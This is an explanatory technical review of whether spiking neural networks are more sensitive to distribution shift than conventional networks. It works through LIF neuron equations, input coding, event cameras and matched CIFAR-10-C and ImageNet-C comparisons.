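# Robustness of spiking neural networks to distribution shift

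## Spiking networks, event cameras and distribution shift

The units of a spiking neural network (SNN) accumulate input over time and send a brief binary pulse, called a spike, when the sum crosses a threshold. In a conventional artificial neural network (ANN), such as an ordinary convolutional image classifier, each unit passes on a continuous value instead. Processing spikes takes little energy, which makes SNNs attractive for drones, implants and other small devices where the network sits next to the sensor and runs on little power. Sensors on these devices encounter changing light, noise, weather and motion, often in forms absent from the training data. This kind of mismatch is called a distribution shift. Many papers state that SNNs suffer from it more than ANNs do, but far fewer have compared the two directly.

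### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

The standard spiking unit is the leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron. It descends from Louis Lapicque's 1907 experiments, in which he stimulated a frog's leg with electric current. He concluded that a nerve cell behaves roughly like a resistor and a capacitor, building up charge while some of it leaks away. Simulations advance the neuron in discrete time steps, each with three parts.

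- Charge: U(t) = β·V(t−1) + W·X(t)
- Fire: S(t) = 1 if U(t) > θ, otherwise 0
- Reset: V(t) = U(t) − θ·S(t)

X(t) is the input at step t, and W is the weight of the connection. V is the membrane potential, the running sum inside the neuron, and U is that potential just before the reset. β is the fraction of the potential that remains after the leak from one step to the next, and θ is the firing threshold. The example code in *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues, 2021), a widely used tutorial, sets β = 0.9, W = 0.5 and θ = 1. With those values and a constant input of 1, a neuron that starts from zero behaves as follows.

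| Step | Left after leak | After charging (U) | Spike | After reset (V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | no | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.450 | 0.950 | no | 0.950 |
| 3 | 0.855 | 1.355 | yes | 0.355 |
| 4 | 0.320 | 0.820 | no | 0.820 |
| 5 | 0.738 | 1.238 | yes | 0.238 |

The surplus of 0.355 at step 3 remains after the reset and helps the neuron fire again two steps later. This is called a soft reset. With a hard reset, which sets the potential to zero after every spike, the same neuron would fire only once in the five steps.

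The leak matters just as much, because it determines how long a LIF neuron retains the effect of its input. *Rate Coding or Direct Coding* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2022) uses a time constant that halves the potential at every step, so about 6 per cent remains after four steps without input. With β = 0.9, 66 per cent remains. The leak applies once per step, regardless of how much real time a step represents (the network's temporal resolution). With β = 0.9 the potential halves in about 6.6 steps, which is 6.6 milliseconds if a step lasts one millisecond and 66 if it lasts ten. Some networks remove the leak by setting β to 1, which gives the plain integrate-and-fire neuron.

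### Turning a picture into spikes

An ordinary photograph has no time dimension, so a designer must decide how to present it to a network that runs for T time steps. For example, a pixel might have a brightness of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, with T = 5.

In rate coding, the number of spikes represents the value, so this pixel should produce four spikes in five steps. Poisson coding, the usual method, emits a spike independently at each step with probability 0.8. This gives four spikes on average, but a single presentation produces exactly four only 41 per cent of the time. Using more time steps makes the count more reliable but delays the answer.

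Time-to-first-spike coding gives each pixel at most one spike and encodes the pixel's brightness in the spike's timing. Under a simple linear rule, a pixel of brightness 0.8 fires at step 2, one of brightness 0.2 fires at step 5, and a black pixel never fires.

Direct coding skips the conversion and gives the first layer the raw value 0.8 at every step, and that layer's neurons produce the spikes. Given 0.8 instead of 1, the neuron in the table would charge to 0.4, then 0.76, then 1.084, and fire its only spike within the window at step 3. Training adjusts the first layer's weights, so the network in effect learns how to encode its input.

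The choice of input coding affects accuracy even without distribution shift. Kim and colleagues trained the same architectures with Poisson and direct coding on three image datasets and found direct coding generally more accurate. The gap was wider on harder datasets and narrowed as the number of time steps grew. *Spiking Neural Networks for Frame-based and Event-based Single Object Localization* (Barchid, Mennesson and colleagues, 2022) tested SNNs on drawing a box around a cat or dog in a photograph, scored by overlap with the true box. Direct coding reached 77.1 per cent with 4 time steps, Poisson coding 76.4 per cent with 12, and time-to-first-spike coding 68.5 per cent with 16. Direct coding has since become the most common choice for image classification.

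### Training, and the case for spikes at the edge

Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would alter the output. In a spiking network, such a change almost never alters a neuron's spikes, so the derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is infinite. Surrogate-gradient training keeps the hard threshold in the forward pass but uses the slope of a smoother function in the backward pass. Kim and colleagues use a triangle, max(0, 1 − |U − θ|/θ), for this slope. At step 2 in the table, the neuron's potential was 0.95 and it did not spike. The true derivative there is zero, but the triangle gives 0.95, which is enough for training to change the weight.

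The other route is to train a conventional network first and then convert it, replacing each continuous activation with a firing rate. Conversion typically needs many time steps, and because a spike count only approximates the original activation, Eshraghian and colleagues consider a converted network very unlikely to match the original. A converted SNN also keeps the weights the conventional network learned, whereas surrogate-gradient training finds weights suited to spikes, so robustness results for one kind of SNN may not hold for the other.

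People accept these complications to save energy. When a spike reaches a neuron, the hardware adds one weight to the membrane potential, with no multiplication, because the input is 1. Where no spike arrives, there is nothing to compute. In *Burst Spiking Neural Networks*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) estimated the energy needed to classify an image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten categories. Their LIF network needed about 605 million additions and 28 million multiply-and-add operations, or 0.67 millijoules. The conventional version of the same architecture needed 1.7 billion multiply-and-adds, or 7.98 millijoules. This twelvefold saving is calculated from operation counts and leaves out the constraints of real neuromorphic chips (hardware built to run spiking networks).

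### Event cameras

Some sensors, such as event cameras, produce output that is close to spikes. Each pixel in an event camera works independently, and the camera takes no frames. A pixel stores the logarithm of the light intensity at its last report and sends a new report, called an event, when the current value differs from the stored one by more than a contrast threshold C. *E-CHUM* (2025), a paper on detecting people in cities with event cameras, represents an event as a tuple (x, y, t, p): the pixel's two coordinates, a timestamp that is typically precise to a microsecond, and a polarity of +1 for brightening (ON) or −1 for darkening (OFF). According to *Event-based Vision*, a survey by Gallego, Delbrück and colleagues (2019), typical sensors allow thresholds between 10 and 50 per cent change in illumination.

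Suppose C is 0.2 in log units, a change of about 22 per cent, and a passing object raises the intensity at a pixel from 100 to 150. The logarithm rises by 0.41, so the pixel sends two ON events. If the light on the whole scene is halved, the same object raises the intensity from 50 to 75. The ratio is unchanged, so the pixel again sends two ON events. Gallego and colleagues describe this as a built-in invariance to scene illumination, and it is one reason to expect event cameras to cope well with changing light. But the invariance holds only for an ideal pixel under steady lighting. The dimming itself would make every pixel send three OFF events, and real sensors get noisier in dim light, as Ben Miled, Liu and Liu (2024), in *Adaptive Unsupervised Learning-Based 3D Spatiotemporal Filter for Event-Driven Cameras*, observed outdoors. The camera also sends more events per second when an object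 moves faster, so a change of speed alone can make the data differ from the training data.

Most SNN software cannot take events one at a time, so it bins them. It divides the recording into T time slices and collects the events in each slice into a frame, usually with one channel for ON events and one for OFF events. Each frame is the input for one time step and does not preserve the microsecond timing of events within its slice. With ten slices, a time step covers 100 milliseconds of a one-second recording but 200 milliseconds of a two-second recording, although the network is the same.

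### Distribution shift and how to measure it

Distribution shift means that the data a model receives in use differ from its training data while the task stays the same. For example, a pedestrian detector trained in daylight may also have to find pedestrians at dusk. An adversarial attack also changes the input, but the attacker computes the change to make a particular model fail. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) define robustness to natural corruptions as average accuracy over the kinds that occur in practice, and robustness to attacks as accuracy under the worst perturbation within a small size limit.

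SNNs have some reputation for robustness, much of it based on tests with adversarial attacks. Kim and colleagues found that Poisson-coded SNNs kept up to about 20 per cent more accuracy than direct-coded ones under two standard attacks. They explain that these attacks follow the network's gradient back to the pixels, and a random spike generator has no gradient to follow. Natural shifts such as fog do not use gradients, so this result gives little reason to expect the same advantage under them.

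For natural shift the usual yardsticks are CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made by damaging the test images of CIFAR-10 and of ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand categories. There are 15 standard corruption types:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

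Many of the corruption types represent a physical cause. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, and bit errors can cause impulse noise. Each type has five severity levels, giving 75 versions of the test set, and the rules forbid training the model on any of them. Hendrycks and Dietterich added four further types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for use during development. Some SNN papers average over the 15 types, others, including that of Zhang and colleagues, average over all 19, and some report only severity 5, so averages from different papers are often not comparable. The benchmarks also use still images, so under direct coding the network receives the same corrupted picture at every time step, and any weakness to changes in timing is not tested.

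Retention, a common summary figure, is performance on changed input divided by performance on clean input. The conventional network of Zhang and colleagues correctly classified 95.84 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images and, on average, 84.71 per cent of corrupted ones. Its retention is therefore 84.71 / 95.84 = 0.884, or about 88 per cent.

Retention allows a comparison between models that start from different accuracies, but it can make a poor model look robust. A classifier that guesses at random among ten categories scores 10 per cent on everything and has a perfect retention of 1. Raw accuracy can also make a model look more robust than it is. Hendrycks and Dietterich compared AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, with the later ResNet-50. ResNet-50 made far fewer errors on corrupted images, but its decline from its own clean accuracy was about 5 per cent larger than AlexNet's. Most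 of its apparent robustness came from better overall accuracy. A fair report therefore gives both retention and raw accuracy.

### Why a claim of special sensitivity needs a matched comparison

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025) state that SNNs are particularly vulnerable to shift because small input changes disrupt their spike patterns. Their paper, *SPACE*, presents a method for adjusting a deployed SNN to the unlabelled data it is receiving. Before adjustment, one of their SNNs averaged 66.6 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, and only 22.5 per cent under the contrast corruption. These results show that the SNNs they tested do badly on heavily corrupted images, but they tested no conventional networks, so it is unclear whether one would have done any better.

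Measuring how much of the loss is due to spiking requires comparing a spiking and a conventional network with the same architecture, data and training. In such a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the LIF network's accuracy fell from 95.0 to 71.5 per cent at severity 5, a loss of 23.5 points. The matched conventional network lost 21.9 points, so only 1.6 points of the LIF network's loss remain to be attributed to spiking.

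Results for one spiking design may not hold for others, because the input code can change whether an SNN looks more or less robust than a conventional network. In the localisation test of Barchid and colleagues, Gaussian noise made the conventional network lose 4.35 per cent of its score, while the direct-coded SNN lost 6.34 per cent and the Poisson-coded SNN lost 0.87 per cent. However, the Poisson-coded SNN started from a lower clean score than the conventional network, 76.4 against 80.1.

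A conventional image classifier can never match an SNN exactly, because it has no time steps or membrane potential. Event recordings make a fair comparison even harder. Barchid and colleagues gave their conventional network the same T frames as the SNN and added up the resulting feature maps, which discards the order of the frames. An SNN might do better on such data simply because it has memory. A conventional network with recurrent connections would be a closer comparison, since it also carries information from one step to the next.

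## What the neuron equations predict when the input changes

Luo and colleagues claim that SNNs are especially vulnerable because encoding information over time makes them highly sensitive to changes in the input distribution. The equations of the LIF neuron provide a way to check this reasoning without accuracy figures. They predict that a spiking neuron overreacts to a small input change under some conditions and removes the change completely under others.

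### The source of the sensitivity claim

Luo and colleagues cite *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons* (Bellec, Scherr and colleagues, 2020) at this point, but that paper is about a different subject. It introduced e-prop, a rule for training recurrent SNNs without storing the network's whole history. Bellec, Scherr and colleagues tested e-prop on recognising speech sounds, on remembering which side of a virtual corridor had shown more cues, and on two Atari games, to see how close it comes to backpropagation through time, the standard method, which does store the history. None of their main results comes from a network that trained on one kind of input and then received another. One of their speech networks did its task with no neuron firing more than 12 times a second, which shows that an SNN can work with sparse activity, but a code that uses few,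 timed spikes is not necessarily fragile.

Yang, Zhang and Liu had made this claim before either paper, in *Robustness of classification ability of spiking neural networks* (2018). They wrote that spiking neurons are "particularly sensitive" to input signals because they encode values in the time differences between pulses. But their experiments showed little of this sensitivity. When they added sinusoidal and Gaussian disturbances to four small classification problems, the largest drop in accuracy was from 87.5 to 82.2 per cent. On satellite measurements of land cover, the strongest sinusoidal disturbance lowered accuracy by about one point.

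These tests are also weak evidence for robustness. For the iris flower data, even the accuracy listed as undisturbed falls from 96.5 to 88.5 per cent as the disturbance grows, which is hard to explain unless the disturbance also affected training. Yang and colleagues did not test a conventional network either.

### A dimmer input delays the first spike or prevents it

In continuous time, the membrane potential U of a LIF neuron with input I follows τ·dU/dt = −U + I, where τ is the membrane time constant. If the potential starts at zero and the input stays constant, the solution is U(t) = I·(1 − e^(−t/τ)). The potential rises quickly at first and then levels off at I. Setting U equal to the threshold θ gives the time of the first spike:

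t = τ · ln(I / (I − θ)), for I greater than θ

If I is at or below θ, the potential never crosses the threshold and the neuron stays silent. The slope of the formula gives the sensitivity of the spike time to the input:

dt/dI = −τθ / (I·(I − θ))

The denominator goes to zero as I approaches θ, so a neuron that only just fires has an almost unlimited sensitivity. Bellec and colleagues give 20 milliseconds as a typical membrane time constant. With τ = 20 ms and θ = 1, a 20 per cent reduction of the input has these effects:

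| Input I | First spike | Slope (ms per unit of input) | First spike after 20% dimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 ms | −1 | 5.8 ms |
| 2 | 13.9 ms | −10 | 19.6 ms |
| 1.5 | 22.0 ms | −27 | 35.8 ms |
| 1.2 | 35.8 ms | −83 | never |

The same dimming delays a strongly driven neuron by about a millisecond and silences a weakly driven one. Brightening has a smaller effect than dimming. If I rises from 2 to 2.4, the first spike comes 3.1 ms earlier, while a fall from 2 to 1.6 delays it by 5.8 ms.

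The effect on a network depends on how the next layer uses the spikes. Dimming all inputs by the same factor does not change the order in which identical neurons fire, apart from those that stop firing, but it lengthens the intervals between their spikes. Neurons with inputs of 2 and 1.6, for example, fire 5.8 ms apart before the dimming and 10.8 ms apart after it. A readout that uses only the order would give the same answer. A LIF neuron in the next layer would be affected more, because more of the first spike's effect leaks away before the second arrives.

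These calculations do not show that an SNN is more sensitive than a conventional network. Take a conventional unit with the same threshold, whose output is I − 1 when I is above 1 and zero otherwise. Its output also drops to zero when its input falls from 1.2 to 0.96. When the input falls from 2 to 1.6, its output falls by 40 per cent, from 1 to 0.6. The firing rate of a LIF neuron that resets to zero after each spike falls by only 29 per cent for the same change, from 72 to 51 spikes per second.

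Close to the threshold the comparison reverses. At an input of 1.01, the conventional unit produces 1 per cent of its output at 2, while the LIF neuron already fires at 15 per cent of its rate at 2. A tiny decrease in the input removes all of those spikes. How harmful a shift is therefore depends on how many neurons operate near their thresholds, which is determined by training and cannot be predicted from the equation alone. Biases and batch normalisation (rescaling a layer's signals by their mean and variance) complicate the prediction further, because a 20 per cent dimmer image may not reduce each neuron's input by 20 per cent.

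### First spikes under noise

The formula assumes a constant input, but the input to a neuron inside a network fluctuates. *Effect of Sample Difficulty on the Time-to-First-Spike of Spiking Neural Networks* (Aydoslu, 2025) therefore treats the membrane potential as a random walk that rises by an average of μ per step, with standard deviation σ. For a neuron with no leak and a threshold of 1, the time to the first spike has a mean of 1/μ steps and a variance of σ²/μ³. If a harder input halves μ from 0.1 to 0.05 and σ stays the same, the mean time doubles from 10 to 20 steps and the variance increases eightfold.

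Psychologists use the same mathematics, called the drift-diffusion model, to describe how people take longer over difficult decisions. The model also predicts that wrong answers tend to be slow, because weak evidence makes both errors and delays more likely.

Aydoslu tested these predictions on SNNs with time-to-first-spike coding and 20 time steps, repeating each experiment 30 times. In an artificial task, the network classified random dots by which of two overlapping clouds they came from. As the centres of the clouds moved closer together, the average time of the first output spike rose from about step 2.4 to step 3.7. The other tasks were MNIST (handwritten digits), N-MNIST (event-camera recordings of those digits) and CIFAR-10.

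Wrong answers came later than correct ones in every set-up, but the gap varied widely. On N-MNIST, the first spike came on average at step 8.4 for wrong answers and step 2.8 for correct ones. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, the averages were 4.6 and 3.9.

The effect of noise on correct answers was less consistent. Aydoslu fitted spike time as a linear function of the noise levels in training and testing. For a convolutional network trained on clean MNIST, the fitted delay is about 0.4 steps at the strongest noise tested. For a large network on CIFAR-10, the delay is about 0.04 steps, too small to matter. For the small CIFAR-10 network, noise makes the first spike about 0.3 steps earlier. Aydoslu suggests that this network, which reached only about 60 per cent accuracy, had never learned robust features.

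Aydoslu adjusted the brightness histograms of the noisy images to match those of the clean images, so that the number of input spikes stayed about the same. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of a disrupted pattern from that of a change in brightness. With a real sensor, poor light would both disrupt the pattern and dim the image, and the constant-input formula predicts an additional delay from the dimming.

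Networks trained on noisy data fired later in most set-ups, even on clean test images. Aydoslu attributes this to a narrower spread of weights. Training with noise narrowed the spread in all but one of the image set-ups. In simulations of a leaky neuron with a limited number of input spikes, a narrower spread delayed the first spike. Noise training can therefore make a network both more robust and slower.

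### The leak averages out fast noise but not a lasting change

The membrane potential also has a steadying effect, because it is a running average of the input. The update rule is easiest to analyse in this form:

u[t+1] = α·u[t] + (1 − α)·x[t]

Here x is the input and α is the fraction of the potential that remains after each step. *Error-based or target-based?*, a paper on training recurrent SNNs, uses the same kind of update, with α = e^(−Δt/τ) for a step of length Δt. With a 20 ms time constant and 1 ms steps, α is about 0.95. Some models leave out the factor 1 − α, but Bellec and colleagues note that this makes no difference if the threshold and similar parameters change in proportion.

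Suppose the input is a constant level m plus noise that is independent at each step and has standard deviation σ. Between spikes, noise that arrived k steps ago has a weight of (1 − α)·α^k in the current potential. The variances of independent contributions add, so the variance of the potential is

(1 − α)²·σ²·(1 + α² + α⁴ + …) = σ²·(1 − α)/(1 + α)

The noise is therefore multiplied by √((1 − α)/(1 + α)), which is 0.16 at α = 0.95 and 0.58 at α = 0.5, the value that Kim and colleagues used. The constant level contributes m·(1 − α)·(1 + α + α² + …), which equals m. If fog or dim light causes a lasting change in that level, the whole change reaches the membrane potential, whereas flicker is reduced.

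Noise that persists from one step to the next falls between independent noise and a constant shift. A neuron with α = 0.95 reduces noise to 0.57 of its original size if consecutive values have a correlation of 0.9, compared with 0.16 if they are independent.

All of these factors assume that the neuron has been running for many steps. Modern image classifiers often use only four, starting from a potential of zero. At α = 0.95, the potential after four steps has reached only 19 per cent of the input level, so the fair measure is the size of the noise relative to the accumulated signal:

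| α | Relative noise after many steps | Relative noise after 4 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

No choice of leak can reduce the noise below 0.5 times its original level in four steps, because averaging n independent values reduces noise by at most a factor of √n. With 25 steps, the limit would be 0.2.

The neuron's filter can help with a live sensor whose noise changes from step to step. Under direct coding, the noise in each pixel of a still image is the same at every step, so averaging cannot remove it and the filter doesn't help with the noise corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. A conventional network that keeps a running average of its inputs gets the same noise reduction as a spiking network.

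Some spiking neurons also counteract a lasting change in their input. Bellec and colleagues used neurons whose threshold rises by about 0.07 with each spike and then decays over 0.2 to 2 seconds. At 10 spikes a second and the fastest decay, the threshold settles about 0.14 above its resting value. If a brighter scene doubled the firing rate, this increase in the threshold would double too, which would push the rate back down. Bellec and colleagues added this mechanism to give the network a longer memory and did not test it under changing light. It also needs hundreds of one-millisecond steps to take effect, so it could do little in a network that runs for only four steps.

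### Coarse outputs and flipped spikes

A neuron that runs for four steps can send between zero and four spikes. If the next layer uses the count, there are only five possible values, and one lost spike changes the output by a quarter of its range. For the LIF neuron with β = 0.9, θ = 1 and a soft reset, whose first five steps appeared earlier, the number of spikes depends on the constant input W·X as follows:

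| Input per step (W·X) | Spikes in 4 steps |
|---|---|
| up to 0.29 | 0 |
| 0.29 to 0.53 | 1 |
| 0.53 to 0.79 | 2 |
| 0.79 to 1.00 | 3 |
| above 1.00 | 4 |

With an input of 0.5, this neuron fires once. The input can fall by 41 per cent without changing the spike count, but a 6 per cent rise increases the count to two. The neuron's sensitivity to a shift depends on how close its input is to a value at which the count changes.

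Whether a stepped output is worse than a smooth one depends on the disturbance. Suppose the outputs of many neurons move in steps of 0.25, and their inputs are spread evenly between the points where the output jumps. A disturbance of 0.01 of the range then changes the output of 4 per cent of the neurons by 0.25 each and leaves the rest unchanged. The average change is 0.01, the same as for smooth units that each move by 0.01. But the root-mean-square change is 0.05, five times as large as for the smooth units.

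If the disturbances have random signs, as noise does, the errors partly cancel in the next layer, and their root-mean-square value determines how much remains. The coarse layer then passes on five times as much error, but this difference disappears when the disturbance is as large as 0.25. Uniform dimming also shifts all outputs in the same direction, and this shared shift is equally large in both layers. The calculation therefore predicts that coarse spiking is especially harmful under weak, random noise.

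Changes in one layer can then cause more changes in the next. Suppose a neuron receives 576 binary inputs, as it would from a 3 × 3 patch of a layer with 64 channels, and each weight is either +0.05 or −0.05. If noise flips 2 per cent of the inputs, about 12 of them change, and the neuron's potential typically shifts by 0.05·√12, or 0.17. If the potentials in its layer are spread evenly between 0 and 2, with the threshold at 1, shifts of that size flip the outputs of about 7 per cent of the neurons. The same calculation gives 12 per cent for the next layer and 17 per cent for the one after that, and the rate eventually levels off at about 23 per cent.

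The growth is fastest when few neurons have flipped, because the flip rate in each layer depends on the square root of the rate in the layer before. In a conventional layer, a small output error is at most proportional to the input error, so it can shrink from layer to layer if the weights are small enough. The example assumes random weights, and training may well produce weights that reduce the flips.

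In *Burst Spiking Neural Networks*, Zhang and colleagues measured flips in trained networks, counting one whenever a neuron that was active on the clean image became inactive on the noisy one, or the reverse. In a binary spiking network with 17 convolutional layers, the flip rate rose markedly across the layers as Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 images became stronger. The matched conventional network had a substantially lower flip rate. This supports the prediction that flips build up, and is more direct evidence that spiking networks are especially sensitive than the argument about coding over time.

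However, a flip can change the output by different amounts in the two networks. When a conventional unit crosses zero, its output may fall only from 0.01 to 0, while a binary neuron loses a whole spike. A conventional unit can also fall from 0.9 to 0.3 without counting as a flip. The flip rate therefore does not measure how much total error each network passes on. Accuracy is the better test, and in the earlier comparison at severity 5, the LIF network was only slightly less accurate than its conventional counterpart.

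Zhang and colleagues propose neurons that can fire a burst of up to four spikes in a single time step, depending on how far the potential exceeds the threshold. These burst neurons had a flip rate much closer to that of the conventional network. To help explain this, they prove that a disturbance of size δ, measured in threshold units, changes the burst count by at most δ rounded up to a whole number. But an ordinary binary neuron satisfies the same bound, since its output can never change by more than one spike. The advantage more likely comes from the burst neuron's finer scale, since a change of one spike is only a quarter of its range in each step, compared with the whole range of a binary neuron.

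### When a disturbance leaves the spikes unchanged

The flat parts of the staircase suggest an argument for robustness. If a disturbance is too small to push any neuron across its threshold, the spikes don't change. In *SpikingNav*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) turned this into a formal condition for the recurrent layer that chooses their system's actions. The system is a spiking one that steers a simulated agent through indoor scenes using camera images.

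The condition compares two quantities at each step j. The margin is the smallest distance between any neuron's clean potential and the threshold. The disturbance budget B is an upper limit on how far any potential can have moved:

- Budget: B(j) = g·B(j−1) + d(j)
- Margin: m(j) = the smallest value of |v(j) − θ| over all neurons
- Condition: B(j) < m(j) at every step

Here v is the potential before the reset, and d(j) is the largest change in the input current to any neuron. The factor g limits how much an existing disturbance can grow in one step. It combines the leak with the recurrent connections, and equals the largest sum of absolute weights into any one neuron. B is the largest disturbance in the potentials at the start.

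The proof goes one time step at a time. If every potential moves by less than its distance to the threshold, it stays on the same side of the threshold, so the same neurons fire in the clean and disturbed networks. The reset then acts on the same neurons in both networks and cannot increase the difference between them, so the budget still holds at the next step.

The LIF neuron with an input of 0.5 provides a simple test. Its potentials before the reset are 0.5, 0.95, 1.355, 0.82 and 1.238, so its margins are 0.5, 0.05, 0.355, 0.18 and 0.238. With g = 0.9, a constant disturbance d gives a budget of d at the first step, 1.9d at the second and 2.71d at the third. The second step sets the strictest limit, which is that d must be below 0.026, or about 5 per cent of the input. A rise of more than 5 per cent does change the spikes, but the input can fall by 11 per cent without changing them. The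 condition is correct but conservative, because it ignores the direction of the disturbance.

The condition for this guarantee is much stricter for a whole network, because the neuron closest to its threshold sets the margin. If the potentials of 500 neurons are spread evenly between 0 and 2, with the threshold at 1, the closest one is on average only 0.002 away. Over 100 steps, the smallest margin among the 50,000 values would be about 0.00002 if the values were independent. For comparison, one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image is 0.004 of the full range. The guarantee allows no change in the input when a neuron is exactly at its threshold, and in a large network some neuron almost always comes very close.

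The growth factor g can also make the guarantee useless. With a disturbance of 0.01 per step, the budget never exceeds 0.1 if g is 0.9, but if g is 1.2, it passes 1.8 after 20 steps, which is more than the threshold. The condition does not require g to be below 1. In a layer of 500 neurons, recurrent weights with an average size of only 0.01 add up to 5.

The guarantee also holds only until the first flip. SpikingNav's neurons reset to zero when they fire, so a neuron that just reaches the threshold drops to zero, while one that just misses it keeps nearly all its potential. A tiny disturbance can therefore change the potential by about as much as the threshold. This need not ruin the final decision, since other neurons may compensate.

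Zhang and colleagues use the condition to help explain why SpikingNav coped better with corrupted images than a conventional navigator. However, their main results include no measured margins, so it is not known how often the condition held. Even when it holds, the chosen action can change, because SpikingNav selects actions from the membrane potentials, not the spikes. According to the proof, the action scores can change by at most B times a factor that depends on the output weights. The same limit applies to a conventional recurrent layer with rectified units and the same weights, for disturbances of any size and without requiring a margin.

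In an SNN whose layers exchange only spikes, a disturbance that leaves all the spikes in a layer unchanged is removed completely, because the next layer receives exactly the clean signal. An active conventional unit would pass on at least a small change. But complete removal requires every neuron in the layer to stay on its side of the threshold, and Zhang and colleagues counted neurons that flipped under ordinary Gaussian noise in their image classifier.

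## Image corruption tests against matched conventional networks

Zhang and colleagues measured how many corrupted images a network misclassifies, whereas flip rates describe how a disturbance spreads inside it. They put eight existing spiking designs and one conventional design into the same network of 17 convolutional layers. The spiking versions use direct coding with four time steps, and the conventional version uses rectified units. The researchers tested each version on all 19 corruption types of CIFAR-10-C.

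### CIFAR-10-C

| Design | Main feature | Clean (%) | Corrupted (%) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | rectified units | 95.84 | 84.71 | 0.8840 |
| LIF | standard spiking neuron | 95.04 | 82.92 | 0.8725 |
| PLIF | learned leak | 95.08 | 83.27 | 0.8758 |
| GLIF | learned gates | 93.94 | 82.80 | 0.8814 |
| SLTT | cheaper training method | 95.08 | 83.77 | 0.8810 |
| NLIF | noisy neurons | 94.69 | 80.46 | 0.8497 |
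| LTF-ALSF | learned thresholds | 94.48 | 77.85 | 0.8240 |
| PSN | no reset | 95.32 | 84.08 | 0.8821 |
| MPSN | no reset, learned memory | 96.18 | 85.20 | 0.8858 |

The LIF network is 0.8 percentage points less accurate than the conventional one on clean images and 1.8 points less accurate on corrupted ones. If it had kept the same share of its clean accuracy as the conventional network, it would have scored 84.0 per cent on corrupted images, so about 0.7 points of the 1.8-point gap come from its lower clean accuracy and 1.1 from poorer retention. Measured by errors, its relative disadvantage is smaller on corrupted images, where it makes 12 per cent more errors than the conventional network, compared with 19 per cent more on clean ones.

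The LIF network's extra loss is proportionally largest under mild corruption. At severity 1 the conventional network loses 3.6 points and the LIF network 4.1, or 16 per cent more. At severity 5 they lose 21.9 and 23.5 points, a difference of 7 per cent. This fits the earlier calculation, in which coarse outputs did the most harm under weak disturbances, although that calculation covered only random noise and these averages also include blur, weather and digital corruptions.

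Zhang and colleagues fixed the random seeds and report no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much these gaps would change in a second run. The standard deviations in their tables describe the spread across corruption types, not across training runs. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error of each clean accuracy is about 0.2 points, so the choice of images probably does not explain the clean gap, but a different random initialisation might. Seven of the eight spiking designs have both a lower corrupted score and a lower retention than the conventional network. However, all eight comparisons use the same single conventional network, so they are not independent replications. If that network's training run was a lucky one, all the spiking designs look worse than they are.

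The burst neuron that Zhang and colleagues proposed scores 85.95 per cent on corrupted images. They had a reason to tune it more carefully than the designs they compared it with, which makes its lead less certain. This incentive has no obvious effect on the gap between the LIF and conventional networks, since they proposed neither.

Accuracy on corrupted images varies by 7.4 points among spiking designs, from LTF-ALSF to MPSN, which is much more than the difference between LIF and conventional units. The two best designs, PSN and MPSN, send binary spikes but drop the reset and compute the membrane potential as a weighted sum of the inputs at all time steps. MPSN, an earlier design from largely the same research group, scores half a point above the conventional network. When Zhang and colleagues limited their burst neuron to one spike per step, it stayed level with the conventional network,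 at 84.84 per cent. On this dataset, binary output alone does not make a network less robust than a conventional one.

### ImageNet-C

The gaps are wider on the harder ImageNet-C. Here Zhang and colleagues tested ResNets, a standard family of image classifiers numbered by layer count, and SEW ResNets, a spiking version. They also tested conventional networks with activations rounded to 256 levels (8-bit) or 16 levels (4-bit). Each cell gives clean accuracy, corrupted accuracy and retention.

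| Network | 18 layers | 34 layers | 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 69.8 / 34.4 / 0.49 | 73.3 / 39.7 / 0.54 | 76.1 / 40.9 / 0.54 |
| Conventional, 8-bit | 68.1 / 30.1 / 0.44 | 71.5 / 34.9 / 0.49 | 74.5 / 36.1 / 0.48 |
| Conventional, 4-bit | 66.4 / 27.8 / 0.42 | 69.7 / 32.3 / 0.46 | 72.1 / 30.8 / 0.43 |
| SEW ResNet | 63.2 / 24.3 / 0.39 | 67.0 / 28.0 / 0.42 | 67.6 / 26.6 / 0.39 |
| SEW ResNet with MPSN | 67.9 / 29.1 / 0.43 | 71.3 / 34.2 / 0.48 | 71.6 / 31.0 / 0.43 |

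With 18 layers, the plain SEW ResNet scores 6.6 points below the conventional network on clean images and 10.1 points below it on corrupted ones. The large clean gap makes it hard to tell how much of the corrupted gap is due to robustness. The 18-layer burst network allows a clearer comparison because it matches the conventional network on clean images, with 69.9 against 69.8 per cent. On corrupted images it scores 31.6 per cent, 2.8 points below the conventional network's 34.4 per cent. The two networks are already 3.0 points apart at severity 1.

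Zhang and colleagues report a similar result for the image encoder of SpikingNav. Their numbers are identical to those for a burst network in the ImageNet-C table, so they do not count as a second experiment.

The conventional networks may not be a perfect match. Their three clean accuracies are the same, to two decimals, as those of the pretrained ResNets in the torchvision software library, so Zhang and colleagues probably did not train them with the same settings as the spiking networks. The burst networks also had an advantage because they started from the weights of trained MPSN networks.

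The rounded networks help separate the effect of spikes from the effect of low precision. They have no membrane potentials or time steps, but they also lose much of their robustness. With 18 layers, 8-bit activations lower accuracy by 1.7 points on clean images and by 4.3 points on corrupted images.

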